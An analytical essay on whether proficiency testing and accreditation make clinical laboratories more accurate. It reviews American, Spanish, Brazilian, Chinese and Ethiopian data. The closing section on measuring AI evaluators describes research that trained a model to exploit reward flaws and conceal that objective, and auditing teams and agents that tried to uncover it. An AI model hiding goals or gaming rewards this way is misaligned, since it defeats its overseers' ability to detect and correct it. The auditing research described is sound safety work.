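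Some laboratories in the College's PT programme also belonged to its programme for comparing daily control results, which has no inspectors. These members had a lower total error on PT than non-members for three of four substances: 4.36% against 5.36% for glucose, 2.86% against 3.55% for potassium, and 9.69% against 10.41% for AST. They were no better for phosphorus. Comparing control results may well help a laboratory, but the same pattern would appear if good laboratories simply joined more programmes.

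Accreditation could also improve PT scores without improving patients' results. Lawson and colleagues note that the College requires the laboratories it accredits to deal with any PT failure. This requirement may lead laboratories to correct real faults, but it also gives them an extra reason to take special care with samples they know are tests.

Other factors could make the measured gap between accredited and unaccredited laboratories too small. Tangni and colleagues note that many unaccredited laboratories follow standards much like those for accreditation, and that some may be preparing to apply. At least five of the 12 unaccredited laboratories in the IAEA study had a formal quality system. If such systems improve accuracy even without accreditation, comparing laboratories by accreditation status will underestimate the systems' value. Legal requirements can also complicate the comparison.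 European Union rules require official food-control laboratories to be accredited, so accreditation in that field may reflect a laboratory's legal duties more than its ambition.

Comparing accredited and unaccredited tests within the same laboratory would remove many of these differences, because the director, the budget and many of the staff would be the same. Schemes like FAPAS, which ask whether the method rather than the laboratory is accredited, could collect the data. The nearest result so far comes from King and colleagues. According to Steel and Turner's brief summary of that work, accredited laboratories did no better across all tests, and did worse on the tests that their accreditation covered.

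## Do results improve after a laboratory joins a scheme?

Laboratories' proficiency testing scores usually improve after they join a scheme. Peterson and colleagues considered this beyond question, but they knew of no study proving that proficiency testing reduces errors on patients' samples, and no later study appears to have proved it.

Both statements can be true because scores can rise for reasons that do nothing for patients. Peterson and colleagues listed six reasons. They thought the last three in this table were likely to help patients, and that the first three might not:

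| Why PT scores rise | Are patients' results more accurate? | Could it happen without PT? |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories with chronic problems stop offering the test, or correct the problem | Only if they correct the problem | Yes, but less often |
| Organisers improve the samples and report forms | No | No |
| Staff get used to the scheme | No | No |
| Laboratories find and correct faults in their methods | Yes | Yes, through daily controls |
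| Laboratories adopt better methods | Yes | Yes, when they replace old equipment |
| Staff become better trained and more skilled | Yes | Yes |

The changes most likely to help patients could all happen without proficiency testing (PT), and the two that only PT can produce, better forms and familiarity with the scheme, don't help patients. A convincing study therefore has to show both that laboratories became more accurate on patients' samples and that PT caused the improvement.

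### Two new hormone tests in New York

Nobody normally scores laboratories outside a scheme, so it is hard to know how accurate they are. Rej suggested looking at the first round after a scheme adds a new test, when PT has not yet had a chance to change anything. New York did this for lutropin and follitropin, two hormones that control the ovaries and testes, and tested the laboratories again four months later:

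| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Lutropin: average score | 80.1% | 91.4% |
| Lutropin: laboratories failing | 19 | 6 |
| Follitropin: average score | 85.3% | 96.6% |
| Follitropin: laboratories failing | 10 | 1 |

Four months is too short for instruments in general to have improved much, so proficiency testing very probably caused the change. But Rej attributed the change both to some laboratories no longer offering the tests and to better results from those that continued. He did not say how many stopped.

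Withdrawals can raise an average as well as lower a failure rate. Suppose 100 laboratories take part, of which 80 score 90% and 20 score 40%, for an average of 80%. After the first round, 14 of the low scorers give up the test, and the other laboratories score the same as before. The average rises to 86.5%, and the number of failing laboratories falls from 20 to six.

Withdrawals could explain the whole rise for lutropin only if few laboratories took part. If the 13 laboratories that disappeared from the failing group all withdrew, and had scored 40% on average, their withdrawal would explain the whole rise only if the first round had about 59 participants. Even if all 13 had scored zero, the first round could have had no more than 105. With more than 105 participants, some of the laboratories that stayed must have scored higher the second time.

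Both averages rose by 11.3 points, which suggests a cause common to both tests. Staff may have learned how to handle the samples and fill in the forms, or the second set of samples may have been easier. Laboratories may also have corrected real faults, but the scores would look the same in each case.

### Experience or the passing years?

Lawson and colleagues report results from 1987 to 1993 for EXCEL, another of the College of American Pathologists' PT programmes. They sorted the results by how long each laboratory had taken part. These are the percentages of unacceptable results:

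| Specialty | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine chemistry | 7.4 | 6.7 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| Drug levels | 6.8 | 7.3 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Haematology, numerical results | 6.0 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Common immunology tests | 8.4 | 6.6 | 6.1 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Blood bank | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

All five rates ended lower than they began, although the rate for drug levels rose for the first two years. Laboratories may have learned from PT, but a general improvement over the same years would produce the same pattern.

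Suppose that in any given year every laboratory has the same rate, however long it has been in the scheme, and that equal numbers join each year:

| Laboratories that joined in | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 8% | 7% | 6% |
| 1988 | – | 7% | 6% |
| 1989 | – | – | 6% |

Laboratories in their first year do exactly as well as more experienced ones in the same year, although the overall averages seem to show that experience helps. The average is 7% for laboratories in their first year (8%, 7% and 6%), 6.5% for those in their second and 6% for those in their third.

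To separate the two effects, the College's analysts tracked individual laboratories. The calendar year had a highly significant effect in all four specialties they analysed (p < .001). The effect of experience depended on which laboratories they looked at. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if experience had no effect, so a low value is evidence that experience mattered:

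| Specialty | Followed 1987–93: p (laboratories) | Followed 1989–93: p (laboratories) | Followed 1991–93: p (laboratories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine chemistry | .585 (247) | .487 (632) | .049 (1,379) |
| Haematology, categorical results | .813 (589) | .275 (1,236) | < .001 (2,527) |
| Haematology, numerical results | .077 (612) | .883 (1,298) | < .001 (2,668) |
| Common immunology tests | .065 (444) | .002 (1,009) | .015 (2,249) |

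The 247 chemistry laboratories that the College followed for all seven years showed no sign that experience with PT mattered. Their results improved over the years, which is consistent with better instruments and reagents helping every laboratory. PT may have contributed to the better instruments, but a laboratory would have benefited from them whether or not it had taken part for long.

The groups followed only from 1991 showed a significant effect of experience in every specialty. These groups were much larger, so a smaller effect could be detected. They probably also had more beginners, and if laboratories learn mostly in their first few years, a group that has been in the scheme since 1987 has little left to learn.

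Peterson and colleagues described a learning curve in the College's data over the first three or four years, followed by a slower decline in errors, which they attributed to better methods and training. The early improvement is what one would expect if staff were getting used to the scheme, so it is less useful to patients than the later decline. That later decline is not visible in chemistry, where the error rate was 5.6% in the fourth year and 5.8% afterwards.

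Lawson and colleagues were more positive, concluding that experience with PT is associated with better performance. Their immunology results support this, but for chemistry the conclusion depends on one result that only just reached statistical significance.

### What happens after a failure

The best reason to think that proficiency testing helps patients is that laboratories investigate their failures. A laboratory that finds a badly calibrated analyser will correct it for patients' samples as well.

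Peterson and colleagues cite a 1987 College study in which laboratory directors investigated repeated unacceptable results. Half of the investigations found and corrected a problem with an instrument, a method or another technical part of the testing. Directors blamed the PT materials or forms for only 4.4% of failures. These were the directors' own explanations, but they seem to have had little reason to invent faults in their laboratories when they could have blamed the sample.

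Some of the faults were simple. In a study from 2000, which Peterson and colleagues also cite, more than half of the laboratories tolerated larger errors on their daily controls than the manufacturer recommended. Staff also made mistakes when diluting samples. Both could affect patients' results, and both could be corrected without a new instrument. Another example is the faulty colony counter in Belfast, which the auditors had missed but PT exposed.

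The College writes to the laboratories it accredits when their PT failures form a cluster. Hoeltge, Phillips and colleagues (2005) reviewed a year of these letters in *Detection and correction of systematic laboratory problems*. About 6,300 laboratories had submitted more than 3.5 million PT results, and the College had sent 14,085 reports of failures, along with educational material. Laboratories failed again in 1,304 cases (9.3%). In 119 of those (9.1%), the next PT event was also unsatisfactory. All the systematic problems had gone by the end of the third round of letters.

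Many of the laboratories in these figures would have passed the next event without a letter. Suppose again that 5% of laboratories measure cholesterol like Laboratory D, with its 5% bias, and the rest like the unbiased Laboratory C. If the College wrote to every laboratory that failed two of three events, and none of them changed anything, only about 15% would fail the next event, because most of them would be like D, which passes 82% of the time. Of those that failed, about 18% would fail the event after that.

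This is regression to the mean, in which anyone picked out for an unusually bad run will probably do better next time. The College's figures of 9.3% and 9.1% are lower than 15% and 18%, which suggests that some laboratories corrected something. But the real mixture of laboratories may be quite different from the invented one. A laboratory can also stop failing by taking special care with the next samples or by giving up the test. The College could have learned more by delaying some of its letters, chosen at random, by one event and comparing the two groups.

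Slow reports make it harder to learn from a failure, because after several weeks the reagents may be gone and the cause may be impossible to trace. As late as 2007, according to Peterson and colleagues, some laboratories complained that they had to test new PT samples before receiving the report on the previous ones.

### Schemes that report improvement

Following the same laboratories throughout prevents withdrawals from raising the average. *The Italian External Quality Assessment Program for Cystic Fibrosis Sweat Chloride Test* describes eleven laboratories that stayed in a scheme for the sweat test used to diagnose cystic fibrosis. Their PT results improved significantly. The organisers concluded that the laboratories' clinical testing had improved too, and they may be right, but they inferred this from the PT results.

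A scheme for laboratories that measure antimalarial drugs provides stronger evidence for that conclusion. According to *Benefits of a Pharmacology Antimalarial Reference Standard and Proficiency Testing Program*, overall Z-scores fell by 41% between the first round and the last. (A Z-score is the number of standard deviations between a result and the assigned value, so a score closer to zero is better.) Two laboratories were satisfactory from the start, and nearly all the others improved. They looked for the causes of their systematic errors, usually found them easily and got more accurate results after correcting them. A systematic error in a method is likely to affect patients' samples too. But the organisers also gave technical advice, which may have contributed as much to the improvement as the test samples did.

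Three hospital laboratories in Ethiopia improved even more. Cherie, Deress and colleagues (2024), in *Performances and determinants of proficiency testing in clinical laboratory services*, examined 3,807 proficiency testing results for 30 tests. The failure rate fell from 40.3% in 2020 to 36.3% in 2021 and 20.6% in 2022.

Cherie and colleagues also found that, after allowing for other factors, the odds of failing were about seven times as high in laboratories that had taken no corrective action after PT failures as in those that had. This fits the idea that laboratories learn from failures, but well-managed laboratories may be more likely both to follow up failures and to pass. Searching for the root cause of a failure made no significant difference.

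The fall in failures in the Ethiopian study may be weak evidence of better accuracy, because failure was also linked to other problems. The odds of failing were 7.5 times as high when the laboratory did not report the result in the right units, and 6.1 times as high when it was short of reagents. A laboratory that cannot run a PT sample scores zero, so better supplies would reduce failures. More patients would also get a result, but the results that the laboratory did report would not necessarily be more accurate. The first year of the study was also the first year of the covid-19 pandemic, when supplies may have been unusually poor.

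Some reviewers view such data much more favourably. *Quality assurance for HIV point-of-care testing and treatment monitoring assays* reports "strong evidence" that taking part in PT significantly improves testing. It cites analyses of more than 114 laboratories that measured the amount of HIV in blood and 136 that tested infants for infection. Performance rose with participation in both groups. These are large international schemes, and at least some of the improvement is probably real. But the evidence again shows only that PT scores rise, which Peterson and colleagues did not dispute.

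### Before and after accreditation

Most studies of accreditation have a similar problem because they measure how well a laboratory meets the standard rather than how accurate its results are. Rej cites a five-year American review in which the average number of major deficiencies fell from 16 to six. The laboratories had clearly learned to satisfy their inspectors, but some of the deficiencies they corrected may have been hazards to staff rather than threats to patients' results.

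For a 2024 doctoral thesis, *Examining The Impact Of ISO 15189 2012 Accreditation*, Johnson followed an English laboratory that matches organ donors with recipients. She found no significant relationship between the laboratory's accreditation under ISO 15189 and its rates of errors and repeated tests (P = 0.95). Accreditation was significantly related to turnaround times, both for tissue typing of deceased donors (P = 0.0001) and for the test that checks a recipient's blood for a reaction against the donor (P = 0.05).

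Johnson's result resembles the Brazilian comparison, in which accredited laboratories were more punctual but had no fewer incorrect reports. It is one of the few before-and-after results on errors, and it does not support the view that accreditation reduces them. But it comes from a single laboratory with no comparison group. If errors were already rare, a worthwhile reduction could have gone undetected, and better recording of errors could have masked a real fall, as may have happened in Brazil. Of the staff in the study group, 86% did not consider accreditation value for money, although it cost only 0.56% of the laboratory's budget on average.

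Laboratories with poor facilities might gain much more. The Strengthening Laboratory Management Toward Accreditation (SLMTA) programme trains laboratories in Africa and elsewhere in the procedures that accreditation requires. Auditors use a checklist to give each laboratory a percentage score and a rating of zero to five stars. *Evidence from 617 laboratories in 47 countries for SLMTA-driven improvement* (Yao and Luman, 2014) reports an average score of 39% at the first audit, when 84% of laboratories had no stars.

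A laboratory's score can rise quickly. *One laboratory's progress toward accreditation in Tanzania* (Andiric and Massambu, 2014) describes a rise from 36% to 81% in about a year at a regional hospital in Tanzania. The laboratory had workshops, improvement projects and an expert mentor. *Strengthening laboratory management towards accreditation in Tanzania* reports that only three of the 17 laboratories that entered the accreditation process under the original programme, from 2010 to 2018, became accredited, but 47 of 64 did so under a modified version over the next five years.

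These are real changes in how laboratories work, but they don't show whether test results became more accurate. Luman, Yao and Nkengasong (2014), in *A comprehensive review of the SLMTA literature part 2*, found 28 articles with data on the programme. The main measure was the audit checklist, with a few basic indicators of service. Teaching laboratories what is on a checklist should raise their scores on it, even if some of the items have little effect on accuracy.

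Still, some of the items probably matter. In the Ethiopian hospitals, laboratories that did not run daily controls had 3.8 times the odds of failing PT. A laboratory that starts without such basic checks has more to gain from preparing for accreditation than the Belfast laboratory, whose auditors spent much of their time on document versions. The programme's managers could test this by sending blind samples to participating laboratories before and after the training, and preferably also to laboratories still waiting for a place.

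### Regulated states and randomised trials

A better study would compare similar laboratories, some inside a scheme and some outside it, over the same years. When the US Office of Inspector General's *Quality Assurance Physician Office Labs* (1989) appeared, 16 states had laws on laboratories in doctors' offices and 34 did not regulate them. A researcher could have compared these laboratories in Idaho, which regulated them before Congress did, with those in a similar state that had no rules.

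It would have been difficult in practice. Most of the 16 states exempted many laboratories, and five had not fully put their laws into effect. None could say how many such laboratories it had. National estimates ranged from 20,000 to 200,000, so the Inspector General's staff surveyed 200 randomly chosen physicians and estimated the total at about 98,400.

Accuracy was also hard to compare because laboratories outside the rules had no PT scores unless they had volunteered for a scheme, and volunteers were probably more careful than the rest. For a fair comparison, researchers would have had to send test samples to laboratories inside and outside the rules, or remeasure patients' samples from both.

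The federal rules then extended to laboratories across the country. *The Influence of CLIA '88 on Physician Office Laboratories* (1998) reports that the first draft of the rules drew about 60,000 written comments, an unprecedented number. However, the debate drew on little scientific evidence about how common testing problems were. It is difficult to say what the rules achieved without a good measure of accuracy from before they took effect.

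Peterson and colleagues wanted researchers to follow a group of laboratories and health-care institutions for several years and record PT scores, error rates on patients' samples and patients' outcomes. They also wanted the reason for each PT failure, which CMS did not collect. Such a study would show whether rising scores go with fewer errors on patients' samples, but it would not by itself show that PT caused the reduction.

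Random assignment would solve that problem, but no randomised trial appears to have tested whether PT feedback or accreditation makes laboratories' results more accurate. The trial of computer reminders in general practices tested whether reminders got practices to check their results, not whether the checks improved accuracy.

Elsewhere in health care, the evidence is only slightly better. Flodgren, Gonçalves‐Bradley and Pomey (2016), in *External inspection of compliance with standards for improved healthcare outcomes*, reviewed research on whether outside inspection improves care. Cochrane's summary for general readers, *Can third-party inspections of whether healthcare organisations are fulfilling mandatory standards*, reports that the review found two studies and calls the effect of inspection unclear.

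Neither of the two studies described in SUPPORT Summaries (2016) measured the accuracy of laboratory results. One, from South Africa, measured outcomes including medical records, patient education and patients' satisfaction. Of its eight indicators of quality, only nurses' own perception of clinical quality, participation and teamwork improved significantly. The other study measured hospital-acquired infections under an English inspection programme, and a reanalysis found no significant effect on infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics.

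## Has agreement between laboratories improved over the decades, and why?

Laboratories agree with one another far better than they did in 1946. That year two pathologists, Belk and Sunderman, organised the survey that gave rise to American PT, sending about 60 laboratories solutions of nine substances in water. According to Ricós, Fernández-Calle and colleagues (2022), in *External quality control in laboratory medicine. Progresses and future*, on average about 35% of results were satisfactory, about 50% were unsatisfactory and 15% were gross errors.

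The College of American Pathologists then made the survey national. According to *Seventy-five years of service*, an account of its PT programme, the College was posting samples to 650 laboratories at a time by 1949, and about 500 sent back results. The samples included glucose, urea, chloride, calcium and cholesterol. Perich, Ricós and colleagues (2020), in *Spanish society of laboratory medicine external quality assurance programmes*, give modern figures for the same five substances:

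| Substance | CV between laboratories, Spain, 2018 | 90% of results were within this distance of the peer-group average |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 3.4% | 5.0% |
| Urea | 3.5% | 6.4% |
| Calcium | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| Chloride | not given | 3.9% |
| Cholesterol | not given | 5.5% |

A satisfactory rate of 35% implies a standard deviation of about 22% if Belk and Sunderman accepted results within 10% of the right answer, or about 11% if their limit was 5%. Either way, the scatter in 1946 was several times as large as it is now.

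The Spanish figures make modern laboratories look somewhat better than they are, because each laboratory is compared only with others that use the same method and instrument. But the modern laboratories had harder samples, because serum contains many substances that can interfere with a test and a solution of glucose in water contains none of them.

### The long series

Spain's scheme began in 1981 with 147 laboratories, and about 700 now take part in its various programmes. *Proficiency Testing Accuracy in the United States* (Edson, 2005) compared failure rates in 1994 and 2004 among doctors' offices, clinics and hospitals with fewer than 200 beds. Edson worked for the American Proficiency Institute, which supplied the proficiency testing samples to these sites.

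| Series | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| **Spain: CV between laboratories** | | |
| Potassium | 5.5% (1984) | 2% (2018) |
| ALT, a liver enzyme | close to 50% (early years) | under 5% (2018) |
| Glucose | 6% (1990s) | 3.4% (2018) |
| TSH, a hormone that controls the thyroid | 12% (1999) | 5% (from 2010) |
| **Small US laboratories: share failing** | | |
| Cholesterol | nearly 19% (1994) | 3.2% (2004) |
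| Urine culture containing bacteria | 35% (1994) | 7.3% (2004) |
| Gonorrhoea culture | over 23% (1994) | 6% (2004) |
| Throat culture | nearly 15% (1994) | under 3% (2004) |

All of these are large improvements, but the American starting point makes the laboratories look worse than they were, because many of them were new to PT in 1994. In CMS data covering all enrolled laboratories, the share of PT scores containing a failure fell from 30.6% in 1995, the first year with complete data, to 12.6% in 1996.

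Few laboratories could have replaced their instruments that quickly, so growing familiarity with PT and the withdrawal of failing laboratories are more likely causes. CMS described the rise as consistent with the start-up of PT and expected smaller gains afterwards. Some of the ten-year improvement that Edson reported probably happened for the same reasons within the first two or three years.

Performance also improved between 1994 and 2005 for most of the tests on the federal list, according to an unpublished federal review that Peterson and colleagues mention.

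Kidney tests in Brazil also improved. In *Assessing laboratory performance for markers of kidney injury/function*, Poloni, Vieira and colleagues (2026) analysed results from a Brazilian PT organiser between January 2009 and March 2024. These included about 304,000 results from 4,927 laboratories for creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. CVs fell and the share of acceptable results rose, both for creatinine in blood and for three urine tests. The trends were highly significant (p < 0.0001), which shows that the improvement was real but not that it was large, since even a modest improvement could be highly significant in a series this large.

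### Series that got worse or stood still

In American hospitals, PT failures increased at the start of this century. *Clinical Lab Quality* (2006) reports the share of laboratories whose PT performance was "unsuccessful" under the two-of-three rule. It is a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Between 1999 and 2003, the share rose from 4.1% to 6.8% among laboratories that the College inspected, and from 6.6% to 7.8% among those that the Joint Commission, another private accreditor, inspected. Both bodies mainly inspect hospital laboratories.

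The College inspected roughly 5,400 laboratories, so chance does not plausibly explain the first rise. The second is small enough that it might be chance. A laboratory that offers more tests has more opportunities to fail one. But to explain the College's figures, the number of federally listed tests per laboratory would have had to grow by about two-thirds in four years, and the federal list did not change in that time. Laboratories could also change inspectors, and GAO counted each one under the body that inspected it that year. The College's rate could therefore have risen because weaker laboratories moved to it, without any laboratory getting worse.

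Failures fell over the same years among laboratories inspected by state agencies and COLA, which were mostly in doctors' offices. GAO doubted that this was a real improvement, because many doctors' offices had switched to waived tests and no longer took part in PT. Between 1998 and 2005, the share of US laboratories subject to inspection and PT fell from about 30% to about 19%.

New participants can reduce the measured agreement between laboratories. *National Program for External Quality Assessment of Chinese Newborn Screening Laboratories* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2020) examined tests that look for inherited diseases in a few drops of a baby's blood. CVs between laboratories rose in recent years for two of the tests. Over a similar period, the number of laboratories participating rose from 80 in 2012 to 155 in 2019 for the test that detects a shortage of the enzyme G6PD, and from 53 in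 2013 to 191 in 2019 for the test that measures the hormone 17-OHP. Du and colleagues suggested that inexperienced newcomers might be responsible, or differences in methods and reagents. If newcomers are the reason, measured agreement fell even though none of the established laboratories got worse and more babies gained access to the tests.

Tuberculosis tests in China are more informative because one scheme covered several drugs. Laboratories received strains of the bacterium and had to say which drugs would work against each. *Proficiency of phenotypic drug susceptibility testing for Mycobacterium tuberculosis in China, 2008–2021* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports 13 rounds, over which the number of laboratories grew from about 30 to 546. The share of correct results rose significantly for seven of the nine drugs, but not for pyrazinamide (p = 0.79) or kanamycin (p = 0.12).

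The kanamycin finding is weaker than it looks. Laboratories detected about 80% of kanamycin-resistant strains in the first four rounds and over 90% in every later round. But only 12 laboratories tested kanamycin in 2008, compared with 524 in 2021, so the early rounds had little weight in a test for trend across all the results.

Only one culture method could test for resistance to pyrazinamide, and it was unreliable. If a technician added too many bacteria, the culture became less acidic and the drug stopped working properly, so a susceptible strain could look resistant. Laboratories had seven rounds of proficiency testing in which to improve, but no better method was available to them.

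### Better methods were the main cause

In Spain, the large improvements in agreement came when laboratories changed methods. In 1984 they could choose from more than ten methods for measuring potassium. From 1989 to 2000 they used two, flame photometry (which measures the colour that potassium gives a flame) and electrodes, and after that only electrodes. The CV for ALT fell sharply when laboratories stopped using older colour-based methods, and the CV for TSH more than halved as they moved to methods that measure emitted light.

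The Chinese tuberculosis results support the same explanation. If PT or better management had been enough to raise accuracy, results for pyrazinamide should have improved too, because the laboratories that tested it belonged to the same scheme and also tested other drugs. However, at most 42 laboratories tested pyrazinamide in any round, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from the automation that usually came with them. A laboratory that adopts an automatic analyser with a more specific chemical reaction changes both at once, and none of these series includes laboratories that changed only one.

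The withdrawal of weak laboratories explains part of the American trend but is unlikely to explain Spain's. The Spanish scheme grew nearly fivefold, and no realistic number of departures could reduce a CV from 50% to 5%.

Regulation probably had a strong effect in the first years of compulsory proficiency testing in the United States, though perhaps more on paperwork and on which laboratories offered a test than on accuracy. It cannot have been essential to the long-term trend, because laboratories also improved in the Spanish scheme, which is run by a professional society and emphasises education.

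Tighter limits might also help. Until 1993, the Spanish scheme judged a laboratory by how many standard deviations it was from its peers, so the limits widened when everyone's results were scattered. From 1994 it also used fixed limits based on how much each substance naturally varies in healthy people. Perich and colleagues thought this had probably contributed to the improvement. They also compared Spain with a French scheme, ProBioQual, whose looser limits are based on what current methods can achieve. In Spain, 90% of glucose results were within 5.0% of the peer average, while in France 90% were within 7.3%. Spain had the smaller figure for all 21 substances.

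That pattern is consistent with strict limits making laboratories more precise, but it is not strong evidence because the French figures are three years older and the two schemes used different samples. Spain's CVs were also similar to those in a German scheme (3.4% for glucose in both, and 2.0% against 2.3% for potassium), so Spanish laboratories were not unusually precise by European standards.

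Better samples could account for some of the trend too. Ricós and colleagues describe a Dutch programme that sent laboratories both commutable and ordinary samples for six enzymes. CVs ranged from 2.2% to 4.9% on the commutable samples and from 4.6% to 10.8% on the ordinary ones. An organiser that improved its samples over the years would therefore see CVs fall even if the laboratories' work on patient samples stayed the same.

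### Common calibration and haemoglobin A1c

Even precise laboratories disagree if the manufacturers of their instruments calibrate them to different values. The best-known case is haemoglobin A1c, the marker of long-term glucose control, for which manufacturers had to agree on a common scale.

In 1993 a large American trial showed that tight control of glucose reduces the complications of diabetes. Doctors adopted treatment targets based on the trial's haemoglobin A1c results, but a target of 7% was useful only if a patient's laboratory reported the same number as the trial's laboratory would have. In 1996 a national standardisation programme began certifying manufacturers' methods that agreed closely enough with the trial's method. In 2007 the College began grading its PT for haemoglobin A1c against reference values, using whole blood.

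Federal limits played no part in this, because haemoglobin A1c joined the federal PT list only with the 2024 revision. In 2008 Peterson and colleagues had named it among the important tests missing from the list. Some methods were still biased that year, after 12 years of certification.

Comparing two CVs can show which step in such a sequence did the most. One measures scatter among laboratories that use the same method, and the other measures scatter among all laboratories. Suppose a sample truly contains 7.0%, and three equally common methods read it as 6.5%, 7.0% and 7.5% on average:

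| Situation | CV within one method | CV across all laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4% | 7.1% |
| Laboratories become twice as precise, but calibration stays the same | 2% | 6.2% |
| Manufacturers adopt a common calibration, but precision stays the same | 4% | 4% |
| Both | 2% | 2% |

Most of the disagreement between laboratories comes from differences between methods, so doubling every laboratory's precision barely reduces it. If certifying manufacturers was the decisive step for haemoglobin A1c, the coefficient of variation (CV) across all laboratories should have fallen sharply after 1996, while the CV within each method changed little. The CV within each method should also have fallen if laboratories improved their own work in response to proficiency testing.

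Peer-group PT could not have led to a common calibration by itself, because it hides any bias the whole group shares. PT graded against a reference value would expose that bias, but the manufacturer would still have to correct it.

Results for other substances suggest that calibration matters more than using the same method. Ricós and colleagues report that Spanish laboratories agreed well on magnesium at the concentrations most relevant to patients. The laboratories used three different methods, but all three were calibrated to the same reference method. For alkaline phosphatase, another enzyme, all the laboratories used the same method, but results still differed between makes of instrument.

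A common calibration also needs maintenance. Results for bilirubin, calcium and glucose met the standard for agreement in some years but not others, perhaps because manufacturers changed to new batches of calibration material.

### Laboratories can agree and all be wrong

ALT, the test on which agreement improved most in Spain, shows that laboratories can have a low CV and still share a bias. Since 2015, Spanish laboratories have also received a yearly set of commutable samples with reference values. In 2018 the CV for ALT was 4.9% in the main scheme, but on the commutable samples the largest group of laboratories reported results 16% below the reference value on average. Dutch and Belgian programmes found biases of −14% and −25%.

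Some of this bias arises because the ALT reaction needs pyridoxal phosphate, a form of vitamin B6, and some laboratories use a version of the test without it. Ricós and colleagues found large deviations for that version. If a patient's true ALT is 50 units and a laboratory measures it 16% too low, it reports 42. With a shared cut-off of 45, a doctor would consider the liver normal, and a second laboratory using the same method would probably repeat the error.

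Creatinine tests have a similar problem. The Jaffé method, which is cheap and more than a century old, measures a colour that creatinine produces in an alkaline solution. Glucose and some other substances in blood produce the colour too, so the result can be too high. Enzyme-based methods are more specific to creatinine, although a few substances still interfere with them.

Suppose a sample truly contains 1.00 mg/dL. Laboratories with an enzyme method report 1.00 on average, those with the Jaffé method report 1.20, and each group has a CV of 3%:

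| Methods in use | CV across all laboratories | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Half enzyme, half Jaffé | 9.6% | 10% too high |
| All Jaffé | 3% | 20% too high |
| All enzyme | 3% | none |

If every laboratory switched to the Jaffé method, disagreement between them would fall by two-thirds, but the average error would double. A researcher who looked only at the CV could not tell whether the laboratories had switched to this method or to the better one.

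A wrong assigned value can penalise accurate laboratories. In Poloni and colleagues' data, Jaffé methods supplied about three-quarters of the blood creatinine results. If the laboratories in the example were divided in that proportion and the organiser used the average of all results, the assigned value would be 1.15. An accurate result of 1.00 would then be 13% below the assigned value and fail a 10% limit, while a typical Jaffé result of 1.20 would pass. Comparing laboratories only within peer groups would prevent this but, as Rej feared, would let laboratories keep the worse method.

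The difference matters to patients because doctors can diagnose acute kidney injury if creatinine rises by 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours. A patient who moved between two hospitals using the methods in this example could show two-thirds of that rise without any change in the kidneys.

Most Brazilian laboratories in the scheme still used the Jaffé method after 15 years of falling CVs. Poloni and colleagues thought cost was a likely reason. They had not checked whether their samples were commutable, so their data cannot show how large the bias is in patients' results.

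Potassium is more encouraging because it improved in both respects. Its CV fell to 2%, and it was one of only two substances out of 18 that Ricós and colleagues considered standardised after four years of tests with commutable samples. For most of the other 16, the biases between groups of laboratories were too large.

### What tighter American limits might change

The revised US limits, which first applied for a full year in 2025, can be used to test whether a stricter standard makes laboratories more accurate or only makes more of them fail. CMS does not appear to have published national failure rates for the new limits yet, but it is possible to work out what would happen if laboratories did not change.

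For glucose, the limit fell from 10% to 8%. If laboratories have no bias and their errors follow a normal curve, the chance of failing an event changes as follows:

| Laboratory's standard deviation | Fails under the 10% limit | Fails under the 8% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | under 0.01% | 0.06% |
| 4% | 0.15% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 9.6% |

A laboratory with a standard deviation of 4% becomes about 12 times as likely to fail, although its patients' results are as accurate as before. It would have to reduce its standard deviation to 3.2% to return to its old failure rate. A jump in failures in 2025 would therefore not mean that laboratories had got worse, and a return to the old rate a few years later could mean that they had become more accurate.

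Proficiency testing organisers could separate the two effects by rescoring the glucose results they already hold from before the change under the 8% limit. If 2% of laboratories would have failed in 2023 under the new limit and 2% failed in 2025, the stricter standard changed only the pass rate. If only 1% failed in 2025, the laboratories' results improved. The organisers would have to compare the same laboratories in both years.

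They should also compare glucose with cholesterol, whose limit is still 10%. New instruments would probably reduce the scatter for both substances, but the stricter glucose limit gives laboratories a new reason to improve only their glucose results. Even if glucose improves more, some of that improvement could come from laboratories taking extra care with PT samples.

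## Can the accuracy of an AI evaluator be measured?

Proficiency testing works because someone outside the laboratory can establish, at least roughly, how much glucose is in a sample. The correct result is harder to establish for an AI evaluator, which here means any person, firm, institute or program that tests an AI model and reports what it finds. A scheme to certify evaluators would need a way to check whether their findings are right.

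How researchers can check an AI evaluator's accuracy depends on the kind of finding. For a capability score, such as the share of programming problems a model solves, they can compare several evaluators' results for the same model. For a claim about hidden behaviour, such as that a model quietly favours one country when it gives policy advice, they can plant a behaviour in a model and see whether the evaluator finds it. For a risk judgement, such as that a model could not carry out AI research without human help, they mostly have to wait for events.

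### Models with a planted behaviour

A known-answer model is one that researchers have given a hidden behaviour on purpose, so they know what an evaluator ought to find.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its training rewards and to hide this objective. They then asked four teams, who did not know the objective, to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*.

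With only four teams, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%, so the teams' methods might fail four times out of five or hardly ever. All four teams also searched the same model, and they might have done much better or worse with a different objective. They can't repeat the test with this objective because they now know the answer.

AI agents (programs that plan and use tools by themselves) can start afresh each time they repeat a task. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent the same task repeatedly, and it found the tested model's objective in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many agents run in parallel raised the success rate to 42%. If the agents' failures were independent, four agents would be enough for a 43% chance of at least one success, so many agents should have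 done better. Either the agents tended to miss the same things, or the combining step sometimes left out the right answer. Bricken and colleagues had also used this model to develop the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

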